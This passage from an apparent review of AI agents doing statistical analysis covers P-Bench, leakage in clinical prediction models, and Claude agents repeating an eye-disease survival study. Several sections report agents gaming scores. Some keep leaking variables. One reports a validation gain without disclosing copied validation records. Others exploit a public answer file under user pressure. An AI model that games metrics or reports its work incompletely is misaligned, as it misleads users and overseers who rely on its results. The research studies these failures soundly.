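Miao and colleagues also trained an agent, Fisher-R1, in versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. They generated 8,642 artificial tasks by simulating data and recording the result of a suitable test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through some of these tasks, each time exploring the data, then checking the assumptions, then choosing a method. The researchers kept 3,851 of its solutions and trained two older Qwen models on them.

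Miao and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those with a higher reward. Up to 90% of the reward depends on how close the p-value is to the answer key, and the remaining 10% on the decision. In the example of 0.04 and 0.0001, the agent would receive 0.9 × e^(−1.84) + 0.1, or about 0.24 out of 1. The model's Strict score rose from 36.3% to 65.7% on easy tasks and from 13.2% to 30.6% on hard ones, about level with GPT-5.4. Because the training reward is nearly the same measure that the benchmark uses, these gains are stronger evidence of skill at P-Bench tasks than of statistical skill in general.

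Miao and colleagues then examined one attempt by Fisher-R1-7B at every task. It passed Strict on 212 and failed on 213. In 78 of the failures, the model or design specification was wrong. These included 29 cases of the wrong method, as well as errors such as entering the wrong variables in a regression. Another 65 failures came from mishandling planted faults or other data-quality problems. They found no purely numerical errors. When the sample, the quantity to estimate, the model, the weights and the standard-error method were right, the p-value was right too. This makes sense because R does the arithmetic. The agent decides what R should calculate, so rerunning its code would only reproduce the result of a wrong decision.

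Tasks with planted faults remained the hardest. The published percentages imply that there were 91 of them, and Fisher-R1-7B solved 21 (23.1%), compared with 191 of the 334 clean tasks (57.2%).

The Qwen model from which Fisher-R1-7B was trained had mostly failed operationally, meaning that its runs broke down before producing a usable result. Training cut these failures from 185 runs to 36, but wrong methods fell only from 50 to 29. The comparison probably understates the improvement in choosing methods, since an agent whose run breaks down early never gets far enough to pick a wrong test. On the 55 tasks whose reference was a Spearman correlation, the number solved rose from 7 to 42. These error counts describe one small model, however, and GPT-5.4's errors may be distributed differently.

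### When several tests are defensible

A p-value that differs from the answer key may still be right, because several methods can be defensible for the same task. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the training reward for this reason.

The benchmark's own examples support this. One task is to determine whether, among seriously ill hospital patients, those in a coma differ in mortality from "the reference disease class", but the request doesn't specify which class that is. The file contains 9,105 patients, but the reference analysis drops 37% of them, partly because of missing values. A statistician might reasonably estimate the missing values and keep more patients, which would change the p-value.

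An artificial training task compares the response times of two groups of servers. The answer key uses a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, and gives a p-value of 0.018. Welch's t-test, which compares means, gives 0.071, and Miao and colleagues count its conclusion as wrong. The rank test fits the request, which is about "different latency distributions". But Welch's test is the natural choice for an engineer who pays for total computing time and therefore cares about the average.

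Larger experiments show how widely results can vary across defensible choices of analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had four models from the Claude and Qwen3 families analyse three datasets in 4,946 runs. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. In the remaining runs, the agents still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis and, on a question about television news and political views, even about the direction of the effect. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods, standard errors and ways of combining survey years. Some prompts pushed the agents to find support for the hypothesis, but on the television question the p-values varied widely under neutral instructions too.

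Human experts also disagree. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

The objection therefore weakens the Strict score considerably. Some of GPT-5.4's failures on easy tasks are probably reasonable analyses that differ from the published one. Strict can also pass a poor method that lands close to the key by luck, especially when the key's p-value is large. P-Bench has no results from statisticians working from the same requests, so there is no way to tell how much disagreement is normal.

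The objection is weaker for the Raw score on hard tasks, although some of those disagreements will also be borderline cases. Under any school of statistics, it is a mistake to treat ten measurements of one person as ten people or to leave an impossible value in the data. The Raw failures are also worse for a user because they change the answer.

Naming the method in the request reduces the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one team from the referee study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. If the user leaves the choice of method to the agent, the report may not mention that choice. Balaji and colleagues call a choice that appears in an agent's code but not in its written account a "silent decision".

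### Choosing a test and reading its result

StatQA, an earlier benchmark introduced in *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024), allowed for multiple defensible tests by listing every applicable method in its answer key. Models had to select the relevant columns and all the suitable methods, without running anything. GPT-4o got 44.2% of the answers exactly right with a plain prompt and 64.8% when the prompt included an example and the conditions for using each method. Three statistics postgraduates got 53.4% with similar reference material. The models mostly recognised the kind of task but chose methods whose conditions the data didn't meet, while the students more often confused the kinds of task.

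Those models are two years old, and in StatQA they were told whether each column was normally distributed, which an agent in P-Bench has to find out. But a perfect answer in StatQA had to include every applicable method, while in practice an analyst needs only one good one.

*StatABench*, by Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), also tests the use of software. Its 404 closed questions cover 18 topics, and about half require the model to call a ready-made statistical function on a dataset. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%. Both did worse on topics that matter for checking assumptions. On questions about whether data follow a given distribution, GPT-5.1 scored 56.7% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.3%. On comparing variances, both scored 45%. Each of these topics has only 20 or 30 questions, so the figures are rough. *StatABench* also rewrote questions that two other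 models had answered correctly, which made the set harder than ordinary textbook exercises.

The P-Bench paper examines 38 practical questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and a Qwen model got right. DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or none at all in 19 cases, broke a rule about format or parameters in 10, and misread a correct result in 9. The paper attributes most of these errors to weak statistical ability. Its own results cast doubt on that, because DeepSeek-V3's score on the practical questions rose from 53.5% to 85.4% in a different harness. The model evidently had much of the knowledge it needed, and the first harness kept it from using that knowledge.

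Misread results were more common in a study of time series (measurements ordered by time). *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested two open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about trends, cycles and anomalies. The best setup, gpt-oss-120b with the raw numbers and a Python tool, answered 78.0% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 65.6% on the other.

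A language-model judge then labelled the errors in each run, including runs that ended in a right answer. Among agents that could see the data only through code, it found an unsuitable overall strategy in 10% of answers and coding mistakes in 4%. It found the wrong method or threshold within a suitable strategy in about a quarter, and a misread result in a third. One agent misread its result when asked to describe how the period of a square wave changes. Its code correctly located the points where the values switch between positive and negative, which end about halfway through. The agent concluded that the wave stops there, but the wave continues in a different pattern that stays above zero.

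These percentages are less reliable than they look, partly because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, was one of the two models under test. It agreed with human labels 90.3% of the time on 36 examples, but the two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.565). The large gap between coding mistakes and mistakes of method is more reliable than any single percentage, and it is consistent with the absence of numerical errors in Fisher-R1-7B's failures.

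### More than one hypothesis

All P-Bench tasks test a single hypothesis at a threshold fixed in advance. Real analyses often test many. If an agent tests 20 unrelated genes that have no effect on a disease, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Even if each of the 20 tests is the right one for its data, the report can still contain a false discovery. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here. The agent has to count every test it ran, including those it doesn't report. The same arithmetic applies when an agent tries many analyses of one question and keeps the best, which a later section covers.

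GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each correctly answered 70% of the 30 StatABench questions on multiple comparisons. However, labelling a question as a multiple-comparisons problem prompts the model to consider a correction. In open-ended work, the agent has to notice by itself that the significance threshold must change as it runs more tests.

P-Bench's scores also don't account for whether an effect is large enough to matter. In a dataset of a million customers, a difference of a few cents in average spending can produce a tiny p-value. An agent that rejects the null hypothesis there would pass on both scores, even if it then recommended a new pricing policy based on that difference.

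## Leakage between training and test data in clinical prediction

The tasks in P-Bench end in a p-value, but many requests in medicine are for a prediction, such as which patients are likely to die in hospital. The agent then returns a model with a score on patients it kept out of training. Leakage makes that score too high. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra build a model of hospital deaths ten times. In all ten runs, it used information that a hospital records only after admission, such as length of stay. When the instructions said the prediction had to be made at admission, it did not use such information in any run.

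### Four routes

Preprocessing before the split is easy to do by accident. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 genes in 50 cancer patients and keeps the 20 that best separate those who relapsed from those who did not. With so many genes, some will separate the two groups by chance. If the researcher picks the genes before splitting the patients, the chosen genes also separate the test patients, because the researcher used their data to choose the genes. The model then scores well on the test set even if no gene is related to relapse. Splitting first and choosing the genes from the training patients alone prevents this.

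Leakage also occurs when the training and test sets both contain data from the same patient. Suppose a study cuts the brain-wave (EEG) recordings of 30 people into 600 short segments and a program assigns the segments at random. Nearly everyone will have segments in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising the person. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count such data as 30 independent cases, not 600, if the model is meant for new people. The same applies to scans of a patient's two eyes. Repeating the random split many times makes the score stable but leaves it too high. The researcher has to put all of a patient's data in the same set.

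Duplicates have a similar effect. A hospital might merge exports from two departments that both list the same admissions. Suppose 30 of 100 test rows are copies of training rows whose labels the model has memorised. It gets all 30 right. If its true accuracy on new patients is 70%, it also gets 49 of the other 70 right, so the measured accuracy is 79%. In general, if a share d of the test rows are memorised copies and the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

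d + (1 − d)a,

and the inflation is d(1 − a). A model that is already 95% accurate would gain only 1.5 points from the same 30 copies.

Finally, a model may use variables recorded after the moment of prediction, or even after the outcome. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science based on machine learning, mentions a prominent paper on predicting high blood pressure that used illegitimate variables. A column showing who takes blood-pressure tablets would be one, because doctors usually prescribe them after the diagnosis. Splitting the patients correctly doesn't help, because the column is filled in for the test patients too and inflates the test score as much as the training score. The problem appears only when a doctor uses the model on a new patient, for whom the column is still empty.

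### Leakage in papers by human researchers

Researchers made all these mistakes long before they had agents. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) sorts them into eight types, from textbook errors to open research problems. According to *REFORMS*, their survey found leakage in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. A later count, in the essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, is about 650 papers, which the essay calls a vast underestimate. Most of the affected fields are medical, perhaps because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully.

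Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex models do much better than decades-old logistic regression. Every such claim failed to reproduce because of leakage, and the complex models had no substantial advantage once the leakage was removed. Reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a standard information sheet for each model.

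These figures don't show whether agents cause leakage more often than people do. The 650 papers are a count of known cases, not a share of all papers, and the agents in the tests described below were deliberately given access to columns that leak.

### How much each route inflates a score

Some kinds of leakage matter far more than others. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured the effects of five leakage mistakes on six public datasets and two artificial ones. For each mistake, Sharma trained correct and leaky versions of the same model on the same split, for a total of 600 pairs, and compared them by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

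| Mistake | Average inflation of the AUROC, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Choosing variables before the split | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into the training set | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling columns before the split | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling in missing values before the split | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

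Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. If a postcode has only two patients and one of them is in the test set, that patient's outcome makes up half the average. In a separate test with logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with about fifty.

Scaling a column before the split made no measurable difference in these tests, although it is a textbook example of leakage. The test rows barely change a column's average, and the average doesn't include the outcomes. Sharma doesn't conclude that scaling before the split is always safe, because earlier research found that preprocessing can bias a score in other settings even when it doesn't use the outcomes.

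The effect of duplicates also depends on the type of model. They inflated the score of random forests, which can learn very specific cases, by 2.55 points, but that of logistic regression by only 0.65. The jump from 70% to 79% in the worked example is the worst case because it assumes perfect memorisation.

The averages depend heavily on the choice of data. Several of the datasets are so easy that a correct model already reaches an AUROC of about 99%, which leaves almost no room for inflation. On a harder one, a survey about extramarital affairs, target encoding added 9.79 points. The effects of two of the mistakes may be overstated, because Sharma added random columns to the data to make those mistakes possible and so partly determined how large their effects would be. Sharma trained only classical models, without an agent, and the tests don't cover leakage from repeated patients or from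 variables recorded after the outcome.

### The LeakBench audit

LeakBench, from researchers at Peking University and several Beijing hospitals, mainly concerns variables recorded too late. The task is always to predict whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. The three datasets are artificial records with a death rate of about 8%, 430,731 admissions from the American database MIMIC-IV (2.0%), and 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals (0.52%).

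Each dataset has a fixed prediction time. For the artificial and Chinese records it is admission, and for MIMIC-IV it is 24 hours later. Every column j has an availability label,

A_j = 1 if the hospital knows the value by the prediction time, and 0 otherwise.

A column that the agent computes from other columns gets the lowest label among its sources, so a "risk score" calculated from age and length of stay gets 0. A computed column also gets 0 if the agent doesn't declare its sources.

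The agent submits its chosen variables, model type and evaluation plan, and the audit applies six checks. Two are fatal if failed. They require that no patient is in both the training and test data, and that no variable has the label 0. The other four cover whether the predicted probabilities match the observed death rates, whether the agent evaluates each hospital separately, how it handles patients with diagnosis codes the model has never seen, and whether acting on the predictions would be better than treating everyone or no one. If the audit finds leaking columns, it retrains the same pipeline without them. The score with those columns is the apparent score, and the score without them is the leakage-free score.

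Bao and colleagues mostly report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A hospital using a risk model must choose a cut-off above which the model flags a patient. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. A lower cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. The AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. It is 1 for a perfect model and about equal to the death rate for random guessing.

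On the artificial data, the two systems with the highest apparent AUPRC, 0.45 and 0.42, both failed the audit because of leakage. Without the leaking columns, they scored 0.27 and 0.25. The best system that passed every check scored 0.33, so ranking by apparent score would have placed two unusable systems above it. Two of the lower-scoring systems also failed other checks.

The eight systems in this comparison are fixed pipelines, not language models. Bao and colleagues call them agents because they use the word for anything that makes modelling decisions to raise a score. They built some of the pipelines with known faults to test whether the audit would find those faults. The top scorers fail largely because their designers gave them leaking columns.

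A better test is an automatic optimiser that selects its own variables, although it isn't a language model either. It starts with no variables, repeatedly adds the one that most raises the AUROC on the validation data, and stops when no addition raises it further. In all ten runs it selected all three leaking columns, adding the first of them at the third step on average. It selected the same columns when Bao and colleagues had it maximise the AUPRC instead.

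### The hospital records

The Chinese records come from the summary sheet of each hospital stay. The sheet marks which diagnoses the patient already had on arrival. An infection caught on the ward helps predict death, but it is not yet known at admission. Diagnoses that arose during the stay therefore leak information, as do procedures and the length of the stay.

The data must stay on the hospitals' own systems, so Bao and colleagues tested a small language model that could run there, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. It wrote its own analysis code and chose variables that leaked information a doctor would not have at admission. The resulting prediction model had an AUPRC of 0.28 with the leakage and 0.14 without it, which is still far above the roughly 0.005 expected from random guessing. Qwen dropped the invalid variables when instructed to predict at admission.

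These figures come from a single run of an old, small model, but they are plausible because a fixed pipeline retrained on the same records without its leaking columns scored 0.126, and a model the researchers designed by hand scored 0.120.

Leakage raises the AUPRC much more than the AUROC. On MIMIC-IV, the AUPRC rose by 0.38 and the AUROC by 0.07. When deaths are rare, a small change in the share of survivors flagged by mistake makes a large difference to precision. For example, if 520 of 100,000 admissions end in death, a cut-off that catches half of the deaths correctly flags 260 patients. If the model also flags 1% of the 99,480 survivors, it adds 995 false alarms, and precision is 260 / 1,255, or 21%. If a leaking column cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, precision rises to 34%. The AUROC depends on the false-alarm rate, which has changed by only half a percentage point.

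The difference would matter to a hospital that relied on the score. At a risk cut-off of 5%, the usual measure adds one point for each correctly flagged death and subtracts 1/19 of a point for each false alarm. By this measure, the fixed pipeline appears to gain 24 points per 10,000 admissions with the leaking columns, but it gains only 13 without them.

### Which language models leak

Bao and colleagues tested larger models on the artificial data. Each agent could inspect the data with Python before it chose its variables. One version of the instructions asked the agent to maximise the AUROC and didn't say when the prediction would be made. The other added that the prediction model had to predict at admission and use no later information. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent chose a leaking variable.

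| Model, month of test in 2026 | Prediction time not stated | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Four small open models, tested without a stated prediction time, also leaked under both a neutral instruction and one that stressed accuracy.

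A request to predict deaths in hospital fairly naturally means predicting them before the outcome is known, which rules out length of stay, since that is known only once the patient has left or died. But nobody had told the agents in the middle column when the model would be used, and for some purposes, such as analysing past deaths, variables from the whole stay might be acceptable. Bao and colleagues describe these runs as a case of a badly specified objective and don't claim that the agents meant to cheat. GPT-6 Astra could evidently apply the rule, because one sentence was enough to make it do so. It could also have asked about the intended use or stated its assumption in the answer, which the agents in the Ambig-DS tests rarely did.

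Claude Fable 5.1 did not need such a sentence. It confirmed that the late variables raise the AUROC, then excluded them because they would be unavailable at admission. This result is encouraging, but it does not support a comparison between developers because there were only three runs and the model worked in a different harness from the others.

The improvement from August to September is also less certain than it looks. The detailed logs of the August runs no longer exist, and the software and settings changed along with the models. Ten runs without leakage are compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. Still, it seems safe to conclude that, at least on this one artificial task, some current models leak when nobody mentions the prediction time and mostly stop when somebody does.

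### Why running the code can reward leakage

When a script crashes, the error message helps the agent find the fault, but a leaking column raises the validation score, so an agent trying to improve the score keeps it. The automatic optimiser in LeakBench uses no language model and introduces leakage for this reason alone.

Leakage may not raise a model's score enough to look suspicious. On LeakBench's artificial data, the leaky models had an AUROC only about 0.06 higher than the clean ones, which a user could easily attribute to good modelling. The error would be easier to notice in the first section's example, where a script predicts the outcome from itself and would get an almost perfect score.

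*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that compared several versions of a model and chose one trained with 80 additional samples, because its validation accuracy was 75.00% and the baseline's was 71.67%. Eight of the additional samples were slightly altered copies of validation records. The agent reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points without mentioning the copies. When it had to trace where the additional samples came from, it found the copies, disclosed them and delivered the baseline. The percentages would fit a validation set of 60 records, in which case the chosen model classified only two more records correctly than the baseline.

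Users can make this worse by asking only for a higher score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a user saw only the score on a public evaluation file, which included the answers, and repeatedly pressed the agent to raise that score. The researchers counted 403 runs that exploited the file across 34 tasks and 13 agents. Stronger models exploited it more often, and agents did so sooner under more pressure. An explicit instruction not to use the public answers mostly stopped this, much like the sentence about admission in LeakBench.

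More informative feedback also helps. In a small experiment, Bao and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 a predictive model with three leaking columns. When they only asked it to try again, or told it that the audit had failed, it did not fix the model in any of three runs. When they stated the principle that a variable must be available at the prediction time, it removed all three columns after one round in every run. In two runs it also seems to have removed some legitimate columns, which lowered the score a little.

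A simple program that deletes every column labeled 0 and retrains the prediction model removed the leak as well as a language model did. But someone who knows how hospital records are produced has to supply the labels, and column names are a poor substitute for them. When Bao and colleagues renamed the leaking columns, for example from "length of stay" to "severity index", a filter based on a list of forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. The audit caught it every time because it looks up where a column comes from.

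No independent clinicians have yet checked the audit's labels for the real data, and the audit accepts whatever origin an agent declares for a column. It also doesn't cover leakage in the agent's preprocessing code, so the researcher who chose 20 genes before splitting the patients could pass. The audit's code isn't public yet, so other researchers can't easily repeat the tests. An agent can also cause leakage by looking at the test data during development or by choosing among finished models by their test scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) investigates these problems, which a later section covers.

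### A clean split with the wrong target

A model without leakage can still predict the wrong target. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines a common case in which past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. In its healthcare task, a health system offers extra support to patients who would need the most care without it, and uses future costs as a rough measure of need. Some patients in the records had already received the support, which may have lowered their costs.

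Suppose one group of patients costs $30,000 a year without support and $20,000 with it, and the health system supported half of them in the past. A model trained on all the records predicts $25,000. It therefore ranks this group below one that costs $27,000 and never received support, although the first group needs support more. The model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded cost Y of patients with characteristics X, but the health system needs E[Y(0) | X], their average cost without support. The test score doesn't reveal the difference, because the test patients' costs also reflect past support.

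The simplest remedy is to train only on patients who received no support. This works if there are enough unsupported patients of every kind and if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got support would otherwise have had the same costs as those who didn't.

Zhang and Coston collected 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models asked to write and explain modelling code. Without a hint about the problem, the six models tested in August 2026 wrote suitable code for the healthcare task in 0 of 180 responses. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 3 of 150 responses in September. These five did better on a task about screening calls to a child-welfare hotline (34 of 150) and much better on one about job training (117 of 150). The job-training data are well known in research on cause and effect, so the models may have remembered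 how others analysed them.

The newer models often identified the problem but left it in the code. In 60 of the 150 healthcare responses, the explanation included the fact that support affects costs, but the code still trained on everyone. Only 25 of those 60 contained a clear warning that the predictions were not estimates of costs without support.

A plain description of how the decision affects the outcome and how people will use the predictions nearly eliminated the error in the newer models, which wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses across the three settings. The older models also improved, but with the shortest description they still succeeded only about half the time.

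The healthcare result may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because only about 0.9% of the patients in those records received support. Leaving them out might hardly change the predictions, unless nearly all of them belong to the sickest groups. Zhang and Coston didn't run the code, so they can't say how far off the predictions would have been. The models also answered in a single response, with no chance to revise their work as an agent might. The scoring seems reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the code, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

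A human analyst may not catch the error either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts worked with agents assigned arbitrary preferences about what to measure, whom to include and how to compare them. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of these choices.

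## Scaling and cohort errors in a repeated eye-disease analysis

The tests of clinical prediction looked at one modelling decision at a time. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly carry out a complete clinical analysis from scratch, from the plan to the written conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, whose results they already knew. Of 18 attempts, 17 produced results. Seven of those left 184 eyes out of the main group and five others gave a central estimate that was 7% to 15% too low, but none of these errors stopped the program.

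### The data and the requests

Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020), in *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti–Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor Therapy*, studied 7,802 treated eyes over 118,255 clinic visits. The patients had neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Doctors treat it with repeated injections into the eye. The study measured vision by the number of letters a patient could read on a standard chart. It examined how long an eye took to reach at least 70 letters, how long it stayed there, and how long it took to fall to 35 or fewer. The data and R script are public, and the script's results served as the answer key.

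Wu and colleagues gave the same three requests to three versions of Claude. The first request supplied only the data and a description of the columns, and asked for two research questions. The second named the three outcomes and asked the agent to write and carry out a statistical plan. The third supplied a finished plan, which the researchers had drafted from the published methods. The three versions were Chat, the ordinary conversation window; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom and may choose its own programming language. The researchers ran each combination three times, in separate sessions between February and July 2026, for a total of 27 runs.

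The nine runs that only proposed questions went fairly well. Two graders gave the 18 questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance but 3.0 for novelty. The more original questions tended to be unanswerable with the data. For example, studying why outcomes differ between ethnic groups would require information on income and access to care, which the file doesn't contain.

### Waiting times, hazard ratios and concordance

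Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, which need not be a death. It needs its own methods because many waiting times are incomplete. If a patient moves away after two years without reaching 70 letters, the researcher knows only that the wait was longer than two years. McGuinness, Kasza and colleagues (2021) explain in *Focus on Survival Analysis for Eye Research* that such a patient still counts among those at risk until the last date their status is known.

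The Kaplan–Meier method uses these partial waits. Suppose five eyes start below 70 letters. One reaches 70 after one year, one drops out of the study after two, and one reaches 70 after three. After the first year, 4/5 of the eyes have not yet reached 70. At three years, three eyes remain under observation and one of them reaches 70, so the estimated share that has not yet reached 70 is 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53. The median waiting time is when this share falls to one half.

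A Cox regression relates the waiting time to characteristics of the patient or the eye, such as vision at the start of treatment. It models the hazard, the rate at which eyes that are still waiting reach the outcome, as

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where x is the starting vision, h₀(t) is the rate when x is zero, and the software estimates β from the data. A hazard ratio compares two such rates. In the reference analysis, the ratio for starting vision is 1.434 per five letters, so eyes that start five letters better reach 70 letters at a rate 43% higher.

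The cohort is the group of eyes that meet the conditions for entering an analysis. Concordance extends the AUROC to the time an eye takes to reach the outcome. It is the share of pairs of eyes that the model put in the right order, counting only pairs for which the records show which eye reached the outcome first. As with the AUROC, guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows the results for the first outcome, the time to reach 70 letters. Wu and colleagues did not list a concordance for every run.

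| Runs | Eyes in the cohort | Hazard ratio for starting vision | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Own plan: Chat 1 | 5,794 | script crashed | 0.700 after a rerun |
| Own plan: Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per single letter | 0.749 |
| Own plan: Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | not listed |
| Own plan: Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Own plan: Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | not listed |
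| Supplied plan: Chat 3, Code 2 and 3, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.430 to 1.436 | 0.753 (Code 2) |
| Supplied plan: Chat 1 and 2, Code 1 | 5,978 | 1.219 to 1.264 | not listed |
| Supplied plan: Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |
| Supplied plan: Cowork 3 | no result | no result | no result |

### The missing 184 eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, as did one Cowork run. Wu and colleagues traced the difference in the six runs to a strict inequality, "greater than 0", which excludes values of exactly 0 that "at least 0" would include. Both conditions are valid code and return thousands of eyes, so the kind of runtime check that caught bad joins in RADAR would not have caught this error. Requests in ordinary language also rarely specify whether to include the boundary value.

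The missing eyes are 3.1% of the cohort, and leaving them out seems to have barely changed the estimates. The median wait was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. Two Cowork runs, one on the full cohort and one on the smaller cohort, gave the same hazard ratio of 1.427. The missing eyes may have had no follow-up after the first visit, in which case they would add almost nothing to either method. That would fit with the mishandled survival times of zero that Wu and colleagues list among the silent errors they found.

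The same error could seriously distort the results of other studies. For example, if a study counts survival in days from an operation, a rule of "more than 0 days" removes every patient who died on the day of surgery.

Spelling out the entry conditions mostly solved the problem. With the supplied plan, seven of the eight completed runs analysed 5,978 eyes. According to the article's text, all eight did, but its table lists 5,809 for one Cowork run.

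### A correct number on an unexpected scale

A hazard ratio of 1.075 looks very different from 1.434, but it is almost the same result. In five runs, the agent entered vision in single letters, whereas eye researchers usually report the ratio per five letters, which is one line of the chart. Effects in a Cox regression multiply, so the ratio for a difference of k letters is

e^(kβ) = (e^β)^k,

and 1.075⁵ = 1.44.

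The arithmetic is right, but 1.075 is easy to misread as the effect of a whole line rather than one letter. A clinician who made this mistake would conclude that starting vision hardly matters. For two eyes that start 20 letters (four lines) apart, the correct ratio is 1.075²⁰ = 4.2, while the misreading gives 1.075⁴ = 1.3. Software that checks physical units, covered in the next section, would not catch this because both versions are measured in letters.

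Wu and colleagues classify this as a lack of basic clinical judgment. That seems harsh, at least where the report labels the ratio as per letter, since a reader can then convert it. The plans for the Code runs had not set the scale, and the data don't show which scale ophthalmologists prefer.

### A variable that should have stayed out

An eye's injection count rises over the course of treatment. Analysts usually handle a changing variable like this with the counting-process format, which splits each eye's follow-up into intervals and gives each interval its own row. One row might cover days 0 to 30 with one injection, and the next might cover days 30 to 65 with two.

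According to Wu and colleagues, the supplied plan described this format and included an instruction, with the reason, to leave the injection count out of the regression formula. In all eight completed runs, the agent built the intervals but still included the injection count. This can distort the ratio for starting vision because doctors decide on further injections partly by how the eye is doing, so the count contains some of the same information as the vision measurements.

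In four of the eight runs, the ratio dropped to between 1.219 and 1.264. At 1.219, an eye that starts five letters better reaches the target at a 22% higher rate, about half the 43% in the reference. In the other four runs, the ratio stayed within 0.004 of the reference, even though their formulas also included the variable. Including it therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the way each script assigned the counts to the intervals probably also mattered.

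The article is also inconsistent about what the plan required. According to its text, the plan excluded the injection count, but according to a note to its results table, the count was a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time. The abstract published with the data, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (2020), reports a hazard ratio of 1.123 for the number of injections, so at least one of the original models must have included it. The researcher who did the original analysis confirmed the checks of the agents' code, so the scripts probably did depart from the reference, but it is less certain that the agent ignored a clear instruction.

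### Too many rows

One Cowork run with the supplied plan used Python, while the reference script is in R. It divided the follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference. Its concordance was 0.867 instead of 0.749, so the model appeared better than the published one.

If nothing changes between day 0 and day 60, covering that period with two rows instead of one gives the same Cox estimate. But the extra rows can distort the concordance if the software treats each row as a separate eye when calculating it. Suppose eye A reaches 70 letters after 6 months, eye B after 10 months, and eye C never does in 60 months of follow-up. The model predicts that B will get there first, then A, then C. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so the concordance is 2/3, or 0.67. Now suppose the script splits C's follow-up into five rows of 12 months each. With the same model and patients,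 the concordance rises to 10/11, or 0.91, because A and B are each paired correctly with all five rows.

Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated figure to the excess intervals and to differences between software libraries. The example shows only one way this could happen. They note that the error could not be detected from the model's output alone. The log did contain a clue, since the script used about 14 rows per eye and the reference used about 6, but a reader would need some idea of how many rows to expect to notice it.

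### Good plans, faulty code

The agent's plans resembled those of someone who knows survival analysis. In all nine, it named the Kaplan–Meier method and Cox regression and proposed a further model for competing risks. These are events that prevent researchers from observing the outcome, such as a patient stopping treatment before their vision declines.

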